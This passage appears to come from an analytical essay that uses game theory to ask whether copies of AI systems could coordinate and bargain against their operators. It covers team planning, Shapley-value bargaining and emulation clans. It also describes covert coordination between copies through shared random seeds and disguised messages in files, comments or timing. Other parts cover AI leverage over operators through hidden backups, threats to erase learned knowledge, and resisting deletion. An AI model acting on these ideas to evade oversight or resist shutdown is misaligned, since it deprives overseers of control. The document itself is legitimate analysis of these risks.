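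Celli and Gatti also generated games with random payoffs between 0 and 1, and called the average loss "extremely small". For two teammates with a shared plan against one opponent, in games with 2,048 endings, the worst-case loss is a factor of more than 45, but the average was less than 2. A factor close to 2 would still be a serious loss, so "extremely small" is fair only in comparison with the worst case. Random payoffs also make games easier for a badly informed team, because there are many fairly good endings it might reach. In the game of left and right, the team wins in only 2 of the 16 possible endings.

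How much a team loses in practice will depend on the task. If only one of the three members had to match the opponent, one could always go left and another always right, and the team would win every time without communicating. A search works like this, because one success is enough. Teams lose most when every member has to make the same correct choice at the same moment, as in an attack that fails if anyone starts early.

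Some tasks need no communication. Berker, Tewolde and colleagues (2024), in *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games*, measured how much a player gains from perfect recall, which is what communication gives a team with a shared plan. They proved that a player gains nothing from a better memory if there is no opponent, nothing happens by chance, and the player never faces the same decision twice without knowing it. A complete plan can then settle every step in advance. Memory can matter when there are chance events. In one of their examples, a player sees which of n equally likely events has occurred and has to respond correctly twice, but has forgotten the event by the second time. Its chance of success is 1/n, instead of 1 with perfect recall. Similarly, if one AI system sees which of ten equally likely alarms has gone off and another has to shut down the matching machine without being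 told which it is, a plan made the day before will work one time in ten.

Even calculating how much a team might lose can be difficult. In *What You Earn from What You Learn*, Berker, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) studied the largest gain from perfect recall over all possible payoffs, given only who knows what and when. They proved that computing this gain is harder than the problems SAT solvers can handle, unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false. For a complicated task, an operator may therefore have no practical way to calculate how much a set of isolated AI systems would gain from a communication channel.

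### Planning for many is harder than planning for one

A team also differs from a single player when there is no opponent. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2013; first presented in 2000) compares three planning problems. In each, the planner knows how the world responds to actions and looks for a policy that will earn at least a given reward within a limited number of steps. A policy is a rule for what to do after each series of observations.

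If a single agent always sees the full state of the world, its planning problem is in P, so a computer can solve it in polynomial time. If the agent sees only part of the state, the problem is PSPACE-complete, and known exact methods may need exponential time. If two or more agents share a goal but each sees only its own observations, the problem is a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP). Bernstein and colleagues proved that this problem is NEXP-complete, so no method can solve every case in polynomial time. The worst cases probably take doubly exponential time. For an input of size 10, an exponential such as 2¹⁰ is about a thousand, while a double exponential such as 2 to the power of 2¹⁰ has more than 300 digits.

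A single agent can summarise everything it has seen as a set of probabilities for the current state of the world and plan from there. A team member also has to consider what the others may have seen and how they will respond. Bernstein and colleagues' proof uses a puzzle about fitting coloured tiles together on an enormous square board. Each of two agents learns the coordinates of one square and names a tile for it. If the squares are the same or next to each other, the agents avoid a penalty only if their tiles are compatible. Because neither knows which square the other has, they can be sure of success only if both have memorised the same correct solution for the whole board. That solution is exponentially longer than the coordinates, which take only a few digits to write down.

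Free communication removes the extra difficulty of planning for a team. *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem* (2011) proves that a team whose members can freely share all their observations has the same planning problem as a single agent that sees only part of its environment. That problem is still hard (PSPACE-complete). If messages carry a penalty, the worst case is as hard as with no communication, because the penalty could be so high that no member would ever send one.

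These results concern the best possible plan in the hardest cases, but people often coordinate well enough with a rough plan. The results also apply to any system whose parts can't communicate with one another. A superintelligence running a thousand robots without a radio link would face the same planning problem as a team. It would probably find better plans than a human-level population could, but each robot would still be unable to react to what only another robot had seen.

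### Shared seeds and channels between copies

None of these theorems is about copies of an AI model, so applying them to copies is an inference. The inference assumes that the copies have the same goal, and copies with the same weights may not.

Copies could obtain a shared plan without meeting. Programs usually make random choices using a seed, a number from which they generate a long series of seemingly random numbers. Two copies with the same seed can generate the same series and use it as a shared coin toss. They also have to interpret the numbers in the same way, for example by going left on odd numbers, but copies of one model are probably more likely than strangers to settle on the same convention. In the game of left and right, a secret shared seed would raise their chance of winning from 1/8 to 1/2.

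The seed helps only if the opponent doesn't know it. If the opponent can work out that all three copies will go left, it will choose right and win every time, so the copies would do better with separate coins. People who run AI systems can usually set or record the seeds, so they may be able to remove this advantage. But copies might also use a public event, such as the last digit of a share price. This works even if the opponent can see the event too, as long as it has to choose before the event happens.

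Copies can't learn from a seed what other copies have seen since they started running. For that they need a channel, which can be anything one copy can change and another can notice, such as a shared file, a comment in a program or the time a task finishes. The example with the announced bit suggests that an operator who reads every message but doesn't know the shared secret may learn nothing from a well-disguised one, although the operator could still block it.

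Unreliable channels are a bigger problem for large teams. Suppose the observer's message has a 90% chance of reaching each teammate, and anyone who misses it follows a secret shared coin. The coin is right half the time. When it is wrong, the team wins only if everyone gets the message. Three teammates all get the message about 73% of the time, so the team wins about 86% of the time overall. With 100 teammates, the chance that everyone gets the message is less than 1 in 30,000, so the team wins hardly more often than with the coin alone. Sending the message several times would help, if the team had the time and bandwidth.

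Identical copies have a further difficulty when they need to do different things. Suppose two of them must search two servers, one each. If they have the same instructions, information and random seed, they will make the same choice and fail every time. If they choose randomly and independently, they succeed half the time, and if one is labelled "1" and the other "2", they can always succeed. Berker and colleagues' 2024 paper has a more extreme example, a player called Lenny who has to choose left for the first half of a game and right for the second half. His memory resets after every move, so he never knows which move he is making. The best he can do is choose at random, which in a ten-move game succeeds once in 1,024 attempts on average. Game theorists call this absentmindedness, and Carminati and colleagues rule it out by assuming that everyone knows how many moves have been made. Numbering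 the copies would usually solve the problem, but an operator could withhold the numbers.

### When the assumptions fail

The equivalence theorem requires identical payoffs because members with different payoffs might lie to the mediator. But small differences in goals need not matter. Suppose the observer gets the team's payoff of 1 for a win, plus a private bonus if it reports "left". When the opponent has gone right, the observer will still tell the truth as long as the bonus is less than 1. With a larger bonus, it will always report "left", so the others will learn nothing from its reports and the team will have to rely on its shared coin again.

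The theorem also assumes a zero-sum conflict. When both sides could gain from a deal, acting as a single player with a perfect memory can make everyone worse off, including that player. Berker and colleagues illustrate this with an investor, Alice, who can try out an investment bot before she trusts it with her money. If the bot cheats during the trial, she finds out and leaves. A bot that can't remember whether the trial is over therefore finds cheating too risky and behaves honestly, so Alice trusts it and both profit. If the bot does remember, it will behave well during the trial and then steal the money. Alice foresees this and never starts. Two copies of the bot, one in the trial and one in charge of the money, would presumably also behave honestly if neither could tell which it was. If a channel between them let them find out, Alice would no longer trust them and they would lose their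 share of the profits.

The opponent in the theorem is also a single player. The people facing a population of AI systems would include rival companies and governments with their own goals, and they might coordinate worse than the AI systems do. So even a population that fell well short of one superintelligence could be more united than the people dealing with it.

Finally, the members have to be able to trust their messages, and the messages have to be worth sending. If the opponent can forge the observer's reports, the others should ignore them unless they can check who sent them. The cost of messages matters more as the team grows. In the game of left and right, the observer needs to write to its three teammates only when the shared coin has come out wrong, and doing so is worthwhile if three messages cost less than the prize of 1. With 1,000 teammates and a separate message to each, a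 message would have to cost less than a thousandth of the prize. For AI systems at work today, messages mainly use computing power, and Kim and colleagues found that they could use up much of a team's budget. Copies under supervision would also risk somebody noticing their messages.

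## Does being copied strengthen an AI's bargaining position?

An AI system's copies could be its best allies in a negotiation, since they start with the same dispositions, but they are also its closest competitors, because any of them can do the work that another refuses. Whether copying strengthens the AI side depends mainly on how many copies a job takes and whether they bargain together.

### One human and nine AI systems

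Suppose a human and nine AI systems can together produce a gain of 1 and must divide it. Neither the human nor the AI systems can produce anything without the other. In 1953, the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide such gains. Imagine that the parties enter a room one at a time, with every order equally likely, and that each receives whatever its arrival adds to what the group in the room can produce. A party's Shapley value is the average amount it receives over all the orders.

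If any one AI is enough for the job, the human adds 1 unless they enter first, because otherwise at least one AI is already there. The chance of the human entering first is 1/10, so the human's value is 9/10. The nine AI systems split the remaining 1/10, so each gets 1/90.

If the job needs all nine AI systems and the human, nothing is produced until the tenth party joins, so that party adds the whole gain. Each party has a 1/10 chance of joining last, so the human gets 1/10 of the gain and the AI systems together get 9/10.

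If the nine AI systems bargain as one party, there are only two parties. Each party comes second half the time and adds 1 when it does, so the AI systems together get 1/2, however many of them the job takes.

More generally, suppose there are n AI systems and the job takes k of them. The human adds 1 if at least k of them have already arrived, and is equally likely to come in any of the n + 1 positions. The AI systems therefore get k/(n + 1) in total if they bargain separately. With nine systems, they get more by bargaining as one party if the job takes fewer than five of them, and less if it takes more than five.

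Under the same formula, an owner who needs one AI and has only one gets 1/2 of the gain. If the owner makes a second copy and bargains with each separately, the owner's share rises to 2/3 and the original AI's share falls from 1/2 to 1/6. The second copy is therefore worth making even if it never does any work, as long as it costs less than 1/6 of the gain. If the two copies bargain as one party, the AI side keeps its 1/2 and the owner gains nothing from the second copy. An owner who can make more copies therefore has the most to gain when copies bargain separately.

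Spare copies can weaken the bargaining position of AI systems that would otherwise all be essential. If a job takes nine systems and only nine exist, together they get 9/10 of the job's value, but if the owner has 99 to choose from, the systems' total share falls to 9/100. The nine stay in a strong position only while the owner can't replace them, perhaps because there are no free processors to run other copies or because each has learned something on the job that nobody saved.

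These fractions indicate the direction of the effects more reliably than their size, and they are not forecasts. If nine interchangeable systems competed for one job, they could undercut one another until they earned almost nothing. Ray and Vohra (2025) point out that economists have no widely applicable account of how a group divides a surplus when smaller groups within it have options of their own.

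### When joining forces pays

Workers deciding whether to form a union face the same choice. *Worker Substitutability and Patterns of Unionisation* (Horn and Wolinsky, 1988) models a firm that bargains with two groups of workers, who decide beforehand whether to organise jointly or separately. The groups form a joint union if they are substitutes, meaning one can do the other's work, and separate unions if they are complements, meaning each is worth more when the other is working too.

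Horn and Wolinsky model the bargaining move by move, but the Shapley value leads to the same conclusion. If either group can run the factory alone, the two groups get a combined 1/3 of the gain when they bargain separately and 1/2 when they bargain jointly. If the factory needs both groups, they get 2/3 separately and 1/2 jointly. Horn and Wolinsky also considered how the firm might intervene. An AI's owner could intervene more easily than most employers, because it could turn complements into substitutes by preparing spare copies for every role.

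The economist John Harsanyi described the joint-bargaining paradox in 1977: when everyone's agreement is required, parties can lose by joining forces. If three people must all agree on how to divide a sum of money, and they divide it equally, any two of them together get 2/3. If those two appoint a single negotiator, they give up one of their two vetoes, and an equal split with the third person leaves them with 1/2 together.

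The loss remains when the players value money differently. Imai's *Coalitional Effect in a Pure Bargaining Problem* shows this for three players who must all agree. One values money in proportion to the amount, and the other two value it at the square root of the amount, so each extra pound matters less to them than the last. Imai used the Nash bargaining solution, the division that maximises the product of the players' gains. If the shares are x, y and z, the solution maximises x√y√z, which gives the first player 1/2 and the others 1/4 each. If one of those two represents both, the solution maximises x√(1 − x) instead. The first player then gets 2/3, and the pair's total falls from 1/2 to 1/3.

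But two players can cooperate without merging. Imai argued that the paradox depends on members losing the ability to act individually, and that a coalition able to sign any binding contract could let each member keep its own veto and share the proceeds afterwards. A contract can also make a member a tougher negotiator. In Imai's example, the pair can agree to pay one member in proportion to the square of their joint total. The square cancels the square root, so that member bargains as hard as the first player, and the pair's total rises to 2/3.

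AI systems that could bind themselves to such contracts might therefore bargain together when they were interchangeable and separately when each was essential. Essential systems that bargained separately would get more than a single superintelligence with the same abilities, which would have only one veto. A superintelligence might try to get the same advantage by splitting itself into several agents, but this would work only if the other side accepted that each agent could really refuse.

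Joining forces can also help in less obvious cases. Chae and Heidhues found in *Nash bargaining solution with coalitions and the joint bargaining paradox* that forming a coalition doesn't benefit its members in pure bargaining, where nothing happens without everyone's consent, but can otherwise. Their *Bargaining Power of a Coalition in Parallel Bargaining* shows that a merger can strengthen sellers even when they deal with different buyers in two independent markets, as when broadcasters negotiate with cable companies in two cities. Copies working for unrelated customers might likewise gain from negotiating jointly, although none of them could take over another's job.

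If a union covers only part of the market, outsiders can also profit from its restraint. *Losses Due to Merger* (1980) discusses a finding by Salant, Switzer and Reynolds that merging firms may be worse off in a standard model where each firm chooses how much to produce. In the simplest version of the model, with suitable units, each of n identical firms earns 1/(n + 1)². When there are three firms, any two of them earn 1/8 in total. If those two merge, they earn only 1/9, because they cut production to raise the price and the third firm responds by producing more.

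Even a complete union may not last. Upmann and Müller (2013), in *The Structure of Firm-Specific Labour Unions*, studied two types of labour and found that at least one group does better by resisting a joint union. The nine interchangeable AI systems have a similar problem. If they bargain as one party and share equally, each gets 1/18. If one leaves, the human can choose between two suppliers, the one that left and the remaining eight. By the same formula, each supplier gets 1/6, so the system that left triples its share, while each of the eight gets 1/48. Another can then leave and raise its share from 1/48 to 1/12. Each further system that leaves also raises its share, until all nine bargain separately and get 1/90 each.

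Two copies wouldn't be tempted to split up, since each gets 1/4 if they stay together and 1/6 if they part. But a large group of interchangeable copies needs more than each member's interest in its own share to hold it together.

### Would exact copies cooperate?

Copies might not need a contract if each can predict the others' choices from its own. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, two AI systems that had cut corners got 3 each if both kept silent and 1 each if both reported. If only one reported, it got 4 and the other got 0. If the two are exact copies with identical inputs and the same random seed, they will make the same choice, so the only possible results are 3 each and 1 each. A copy that knows this seems to have a good reason to keep silent.

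The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter extended this reasoning to people in a 1983 column for *Scientific American*, calling it superrationality. A superrational player assumes that equally rational players in the same position will make the same choice, and so makes the choice that is best if everyone makes it. Hofstadter tested the idea on 20 acquaintances in a prisoner's dilemma. Each made a single choice, which counted against each of the other 19 players. Fourteen defected and earned $43 each, while the six who cooperated earned $15 each. If everyone had cooperated, each would have earned $57.

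Causal decision theorists, who hold that a rational agent should choose the act with the best expected effects, reject the argument because one copy's silence doesn't cause the other's. If the other has probability p of keeping silent, silence is worth 3p on average and reporting is worth 4p + (1 − p) = 3p + 1, so reporting is better by 1 whatever p is. On this view, a copy that keeps silent gets good evidence about what the other will do, but passes up a gain it could have had either way. The philosopher David Lewis defended this position in a 1979 paper that compared the dilemma to Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about an agent who faces a reliable predictor of its choice.

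Opponents answer that exact copies are running one computation in two places, not making two separate decisions, so each copy should ask which output of that computation would be best. A causal decision theorist can agree that it would be better if both copies were built to cooperate, but still deny that either has a reason to cooperate when it has to choose.

The dispute matters because similarity alone doesn't produce cooperation. Two exact copies that follow causal decision theory will both report and get 1 each. Experiments are needed to find out how real AI systems would reason, and developers can probably influence that reasoning through training.

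Superrational reasoning would also stop the union of nine from breaking up. A copy that thinks only about its own departure would leave, because it expects 1/6 if it leaves and 1/18 if it stays. If it expects every other copy to reason the same way and leave too, it would get only 1/90 by leaving, so it stays.

### What a different prompt does

In practice, copies rarely have identical inputs, because each has its own prompt (the text that sets its task), role and record of what has happened so far. Let q be the probability that the other copy makes the same choice as this one. For a copy that treats its own choice as evidence about the other's, silence has an expected value of 3q, and reporting has an expected value of q + 4(1 − q), or 4 − 3q. Silence is better only if q is above 2/3. If a lone reporter gets 10 instead of 4, q has to be above 5/6, so a larger reward for reporting alone means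 a copy must be more confident that the other will choose as it does.

Chance alone can push q below the threshold. If two copies have the same 30% tendency to report, but each chooses randomly and independently, they will make the same choice only 58% of the time. One copy's choice is no evidence about the other's, even though they share the same tendency.

A copy has less reason to infer that another copy will choose as it does if their prompts differ in a way that affects the reasons for the choice. A copy whose prompt mentions a reward for reporting can't assume that a copy without that line will also report. A copy that has watched the operator break a promise can't assume that one with no such memory will be equally suspicious. But if the only difference is that one is checking invoices and the other is checking contracts, the inference may be only slightly weaker. If one copy negotiates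 for a buyer and another for a seller, they don't even face the same choice, and it isn't clear which of the seller's options corresponds to the buyer's offer.

An operator can create such differences on purpose. Suppose the nine copies are bargaining as one party, and the operator picks one at random and offers it a separate deal. If every copy would accept such an offer, each has a 1/9 chance of getting 1/6 and an 8/9 chance of getting 1/48. Its expected share is 1/27, less than the 1/18 it gets if all of them would refuse. So before the offer, each copy would want all nine to refuse. Afterwards, the copy that received the offer knows that the others didn't, and it can triple its share by accepting. To refuse, it has to stick to the policy it would have chosen before it knew who would be asked.

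### Goals about the world and goals about oneself

We have assumed so far that each copy cares only about its own share, but whether real copies would depends on their goals. If two copies both want malaria cured, neither cares which of them gets the computing time to work on it. They form a team, so with a shared plan and reliable communication they could act as one player in a conflict. A copy with this goal wouldn't leave the union of nine for a deal that tripled its own share, because the total going to the AI systems, and so to curing malaria, would fall from 1/2 to 1/3.

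Copies can have identically worded goals but no common interest if the goal refers to its holder. When two copies both have the goal "that I survive", "I" means a different copy in each case. If only one server is left, they are in direct conflict. The goal "that at least one of us survives" would give them a common interest.

Many goals that sound impersonal also refer to the AI that holds them. An AI trained to complete its assigned task may care about the task assigned to its own instance, and two such instances could compete for a processor or work for rival clients. An observer may not be able to tell from an instruction's wording which kind of goal training has produced. An AI trained to "finish the report" could care that the report gets finished or that it finishes the report itself. The observer could tell the difference by offering to let another copy finish the report sooner.

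Copies that agree on a goal about the world can still disagree about how to achieve it, especially if they have seen different evidence. But they would have a reason to share that evidence honestly, while copies competing to survive might have a reason to hide it.

### Shulman's superorganisms

Carl Shulman's *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010) gives one of the fullest accounts of how copies might come to share goals. The paper is about emulations, software that reproduces the workings of particular human brains, but its argument relies mostly on copying, deletion and saved states. Shulman defines a superorganism as a group of related emulations willing to sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims.

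The argument relies heavily on deletion. A group can save a worker when it is most productive, start a copy from that state for each short task, and delete the copy when the task is done. Shulman estimated that this might multiply output severalfold for tasks that take less than an hour. The same method keeps loyalties stable, because the group can test a saved worker exhaustively, make as many copies as it needs, and replace each one before experience can change its values.

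Emulations that care only about their own survival would try to escape deletion, but Shulman noted that people disagree about what survival requires. In a 2009 survey, more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives if a machine destroys their body and builds a functionally identical copy elsewhere. Slightly fewer thought the person dies. An emulation with the first view might regard being deleted and restarted from last night's copy as no worse than forgetting an evening. Others might accept deletion as a soldier accepts death, if another copy would carry on their projects.

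Shulman also suggested how self-referring goals could become shared ones. Suppose an emulation, A, cares only about its future selves and is about to split into B and C. A cares about both equally, but once they exist, each might care only about itself. A therefore has a selfish reason to change its motives before the split, so that B and C will care equally about each other.

Competition would favour groups that managed this. If wages barely cover the cost of hardware, a lineage with even a modest advantage in productivity can outbid the others for processors. A superorganism that had developed a better worker could also limit the number of copies, since unlimited copying would drive the worker's wage down to the cost of running it. A group with stable shared values could maintain that limit without patents or courts, but this works only as long as no rival lineage can do the job equally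 well.

The economist Robin Hanson replied in *Shulman On Superorgs*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, that sharing values is harder and less useful than this account assumes. Families, firms and nations benefit from loyalty, but large groups achieve much less of it than small ones. As parts of a big system adapt to local conditions, their values tend to diverge, and finding and removing the differences could take a lot of resources. Replacing every worker with copies of one master version would avoid this but would reduce innovation. The version that is best on average across many tasks may be much worse at each of them than a specialist, and there may be no easy way to merge the specialists back into one mind.

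Hanson also thought that property, contracts and trade could secure most of the benefits. An emulation could agree, before being copied, that each copy would start with certain resources and end when it could no longer pay for its hardware. He thought the case made on Overcoming Bias was at most a reason to expect somewhat larger organisations, not one that covers a civilisation. A commenter there added that shared values aren't enough, because a group whose members all put the individual first would gain little from agreeing on that.

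The objection about drifting values is weaker for current AI models than for emulations. An emulated brain changes as it works, but a model's weights usually stay fixed while it is in use, so restoring its starting dispositions takes almost no effort. The objection about specialists still applies whenever a developer trains separate versions for different jobs. The developer or customer also usually decides when to restart a copy, and can use that power to keep the copies loyal to people instead of to one another.

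### Hanson's clans

Hanson's own account gives copies a looser kind of unity. *The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016) describes an economy run by emulations, or "ems", in which all the copies of one original human form a clan. Ems trust their clans more than people today trust their families or identical twins, so clans borrow money, take part in politics and negotiate over labour as units. They stay united partly by keeping their members from arguing or competing. In a passage reproduced by Econlib, Hanson writes that ems who made a plan and then split up to carry it out are likely to feel like the same person, while copies who openly disagree are likely to see themselves as different people. Clans may therefore stress their shared style and early memories over recent opinions.

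Unity among copies does little to raise their wages. Hanson expected that by the time ems copied from 1,000 humans were competing for jobs, almost all wages would be within roughly a factor of four of the cost of renting hardware. This is probably because clans are substitutes for one another, so a clan that held out for more would lose the work to another. Similarly, in the Shapley example, even a perfectly united group of nine gets only 1/6 if the human can turn to a tenth AI from another developer.

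Employers would also have reasons to keep clans weak. In another post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson argued that industrial economies grew partly by suppressing family clans, whose members cooperated well with each other but found it harder to move, change jobs and deal fairly with outsiders. Copy clans would be even more prone to favour their own members, so Hanson expected firms and cities to watch for favouritism and avoid relying too heavily on any one clan.

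The economist Bryan Caplan made a more basic objection on Econlib. He argued that ems would be more like robots than Hanson supposed, and would belong to their human owners' teams instead of forming clans. In his view, ems would own nothing, so they would have no wages to negotiate. This seems doubtful for faithful copies of human minds, which would presumably keep human ambitions. It could be true of AI models successfully trained to serve their owners. But copies made from the same weights would share any failure of that training, and a customer who used only one developer's model would have no other AI to turn to.

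## How do faster running and saved checkpoints change a negotiation?

A customer with no other AI to turn to has to reach an agreement with the one it has, and the terms may depend on how long each side can wait. Running speed and saved checkpoints both change how much each side loses by waiting. The defender of Skalse's post listed them among the advantages of human-level AI systems, and a single superintelligence would have them too. But sometimes they help the people instead of the AI side.

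### What impatience costs

*Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model* (Rubinstein, 1982) presents the standard model of haggling. Two parties, A and B, take turns proposing how to divide a pie of size 1. Whoever receives an offer can accept it, which ends the talks, or refuse and make a counteroffer one period later. There is no limit on the number of rounds, but both parties prefer to get their share sooner. Each period of delay multiplies the value of a share by δ_A for A and by δ_B for B, where both numbers are between 0 and 1.

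Let a be what A gets when it is A's turn to offer, and b what B gets when it is B's turn. If B refuses, it can get b one period later, which is worth δ_B × b now. A has to offer at least that much and has no reason to offer more, so a = 1 − δ_B × b. By the same reasoning, b = 1 − δ_A × a. Solving the two equations gives

a = (1 − δ_B) / (1 − δ_A × δ_B).

If both numbers are 0.9, the party that goes first gets about 53%. The other accepts at once because it can foresee that holding out would gain it nothing. Rubinstein proved that, under mild conditions, this is the only possible outcome if neither party makes threats it wouldn't carry out.

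The advantage of going first disappears when offers follow one another quickly. Let r_A and r_B be the parties' rates of impatience, meaning how fast a delayed share loses value for each. As the gap between offers shrinks to nothing, A's share approaches r_B / (r_A + r_B). Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989) write in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* that "it always pays to be more patient."

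Suppose a person discounts the future at 5% a year, and an AI that runs 100 times as fast discounts at 5% for each year of its own experience. The AI's rate is then 500% per calendar year, so it gets 5/505, or about 1%, of what the two are dividing. If the AI also discounted at 5% per calendar year, it would get half, whatever its speed. Many goals about the world would lead an AI to discount by the calendar. An AI that wants malaria cured has no reason to value a cure next month less because it can do a lot of thinking before then. The smaller share would go to systems that care about their own experience, such as an emulation that hates waiting.

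A's 1% share also depends on both sides being able to negotiate for as long as they want. *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) distinguishes two reasons for settling: impatience, and the risk that the talks will break down. For example, a rival might launch a cheaper system, or a regulator might ban the project. Both sides face this risk in calendar time, however fast they run. If a breakdown leaves both with nothing and happens at a rate λ, A's share becomes (r_B + λ) / (r_A + r_B + 2λ). If talks break down after ten weeks on average, A, the fast, impatient AI, gets about a third of the total instead of 1%. If they break down after one week on average, it gets 48%.

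An impatient AI can also do better if it has another possible deal. In the model Binmore and colleagues describe, a party's outside option matters only if it is worth more than the share the party would get by staying, in which case the party gets exactly the option's value. An AI that would get 1% by haggling but could get 30% from another customer therefore gets 30%.

These results are for two parties. Binmore and colleagues give an example, due to the economist Avner Shaked, in which three parties must all agree. If they value a share next period at least half as much as the same share now, any division can be an equilibrium. So Rubinstein's formula applies to a population of AI systems only if they bargain as one party.

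### How much faster would an AI think?

Figures far above Amodei's 10 to 100 times human speed sometimes come from a misleading comparison of processors with brain cells. A graphics chip goes through about a billion clock cycles a second, while connections between brain cells typically fire 1 to 100 times a second. *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, a short online post, explains the problem with this comparison.

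A language model produces each token through a long sequence of matrix multiplications, each of which depends on the result of the last. According to the post, a chip needs at least about 0.1 milliseconds to do one of these efficiently. A model with 100 layers needs at least 200 of them in a row, which takes 20 milliseconds, so it can produce about 50 tokens a second. The chip can process many requests during the same 20 milliseconds, which lets more copies run at once but doesn't make any of them faster.

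Epoch AI equates eight hours of a person's thinking with 240,000 tokens, or about 8 tokens a second. A model running at 50 tokens a second would therefore think about six times as fast as a person. To reach Amodei's upper figure, it would need to run at more than 800 tokens a second. The estimate of 50 dates from when the H100 was Nvidia's newest AI chip, so current systems may be considerably faster. But tokens per second can exaggerate a model's speed, because a model may use more tokens than a person for the same work. GPT-5 used between 100,000 and a million tokens for software work that takes a person an hour. At 50 tokens a second, that would take between 33 minutes and five and a half hours.

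In the comments, an engineer who works on AI chips agreed with the post about existing hardware but argued that specialised hardware could go much further. A chip design with a separate circuit for every connection in the model might run it about a million times as fast as a brain, using about 2,400 times as much hardware as one instance of GPT-4 was rumoured to need. The post's author doubted this, partly because signals take time to cross so much silicon. The engineer thought the design would work but that nobody would build it for now, because slower, shared chips earn more from the same silicon. It is therefore reasonable to assume 100 times human speed in examples, while a million times would need hardware that is expensive and hard to hide.

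### Thinking between the other side's moves

The clearest benefit of speed is extra time to prepare. If a person sleeps on an offer for 12 hours, an AI running 100 times as fast as a person has the equivalent of 50 days to think before the reply. It could read every document in the case and draft an answer to each likely counteroffer. If an agreement will go to whoever makes a binding offer first, the AI may also be able to make that offer before anyone else.

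A fast negotiator can also hide how hard it found a decision. *Decision Times Reveal Private Information in Strategic Settings* (Konovalov and Krajbich, 2023) reports bargaining experiments in which buyers could accept or reject a seller's price. The more a buyer would have gained by accepting, the longer they took to reject. A seller could use this delay to estimate what the goods were worth to the buyer. An AI could finish thinking early and send every answer after exactly one hour, while timing the person's replies for clues.

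Whether quick replies help in themselves depends on what the slower side needs its time for. Rubinstein's model spaces the offers evenly. Suppose instead that both sides are equally patient and only their reply times differ. Each can accept or refuse at once, but after refusing, the AI needs one minute to prepare a counteroffer and the person needs 99. Refusing therefore delays a deal by 99 minutes for the person but only one for the AI, and the same algebra as before gives the AI 99% of the pie.

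If the person instead needs 99 minutes to consider any offer, and then accepts it or sends a counteroffer immediately, the result is reversed and the AI gets 1%. An AI that refuses an offer has to wait 99 minutes for an answer to its counteroffer, while a person who refuses waits only one minute. The AI would do better if it could commit to answering slowly, but once an offer has arrived it has no reason to wait. A person who is slow to write counteroffers can draft them in advance or give a lawyer standing instructions.

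When two AI systems bargain very quickly, the result may be unpredictable. Binmore and colleagues point out that if two parties are dividing a dollar in whole cents, and each values a share received next period at more than 99% of the same share received now, any division can be an equilibrium. They thought this would seldom matter, because people usually count money more finely than they count time. That may not be true of systems that can exchange a thousand offers a second.

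Running an AI faster doesn't shorten delays that come from outside it. If people's replies take up nine days of a ten-day negotiation, by the logic of Amdahl's law even an infinitely fast AI can't finish in less than nine days. If the two sides disagree about whether a new material will last for five years, they may have to wait for a test.

### Pausing while the other side decides

An AI whose impatience depends only on the time it experiences can avoid the penalty for running fast by pausing while it waits for replies. Suppose the system that runs 100 times as fast as a person saves a checkpoint after each offer, stops, and restarts when a reply arrives. If it runs for 1% of the time, it experiences time at the same average rate as a person and gets half the pie instead of 1%. If it runs for 0.1% of the time, it is a tenth as impatient as the person per calendar day and gets 91%.

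Pausing also saves money, which could matter even more. Rubinstein considered parties that lose a fixed amount for every period without a deal, and found that the party with the lower cost gets all or nearly all of what is being divided. Suppose a firm and an AI are dividing 1,000, the firm loses 5 a day while they talk, and the AI pays 10 a day for its processors. The AI gets 5 if it makes the first offer and nothing otherwise. If it stops its processors and pays only 1 a day for storage, it gets everything, or all but 1 if the firm offers first. Real negotiations surely don't depend so heavily on a small difference in costs, but the party that loses less by waiting should still do better.

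Pausing does not help an AI wait if its deadline is a calendar date. The world also keeps changing during a pause, so a system that stops for a year may restart to find that a newer model has taken its job. An AI can wait this way only if something will restart it, such as another copy or a timer on its own server. An operator who controls the restart can suspend an AI that has a deadline and leave it stopped until little time is left to bargain.

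### Backups and the threat of deletion

The outcome a party can expect from a negotiation also depends on what the other side could do to it if the talks failed. Binmore and colleagues summarise a game that the mathematician John Nash analysed in 1953, in which each side commits to a threat before they bargain. In a simple case where the two sides can divide a pie in any proportion, each gets half the pie, plus half of its own payoff if both threats are carried out, minus half of the other side's payoff in that event.

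Suppose an operator and an AI are dividing 10 units of value, and both get 0 if they part without a deal. With no threats, each gets 5. Then the operator makes a binding commitment to delete the AI if they fail to agree. Deletion would leave the AI with −6, because it would end a project the AI cares about, and the operator with −1, because it would lose the AI's service. The operator now gets (10 − 1 + 6)/2, or 7.5, and the AI gets 2.5.

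A backup that the operator can't reach makes this threat much weaker. If deletion would destroy only the AI's work since its last save, worth 0.2 to the AI, the operator gets (10 − 1 + 0.2)/2, or 4.6. That is less than the 5 it would get without the threat, so the operator does better not to make it.

The backup helps the AI in bargaining only if the operator believes it exists. If the AI knows about it and the operator doesn't, the operator will hold out for 7.5 and the AI for 5.4. These add up to more than 10, so the talks fail and the operator deletes the AI, which leaves both worse off. The AI therefore has a reason to reveal the backup, although that may start a search for it. The operator's threat to delete the AI also has to be binding. Once the talks have failed, deletion would do nothing but lower the operator's payoff by 1, so an operator that could change its mind wouldn't go through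 with it.

How much a backup protects an AI also depends on its goals. An AI that wants its project finished can rely on a restored copy to continue it. An AI that cares about its own survival has to decide whether being restored from a backup counts as surviving, as Shulman's emulations would.

When the human side holds the backups, the AI's threats lose their force. Suppose an AI has spent a month learning how a firm's systems work and threatens to erase that knowledge. If having to replace it would leave the firm 4 units worse off and erasing it would leave the AI 1 unit worse off, the threat raises the AI's share of the 10 units being divided from 5 to 6.5. If the firm saved a checkpoint every night, it would lose at most a day's learning, and the threat would no longer be worth making.

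An AI could also use checkpoints to rehearse. It could bargain with a copy of itself playing the person, restore both after each attempt, and change one thing at a time. At 100 times human speed, a hundred two-hour rehearsals would take two hours. But the copy would only be guessing how the person would behave, and the AI would probably share any mistaken beliefs the copy had about people.

### Replaying the same negotiation

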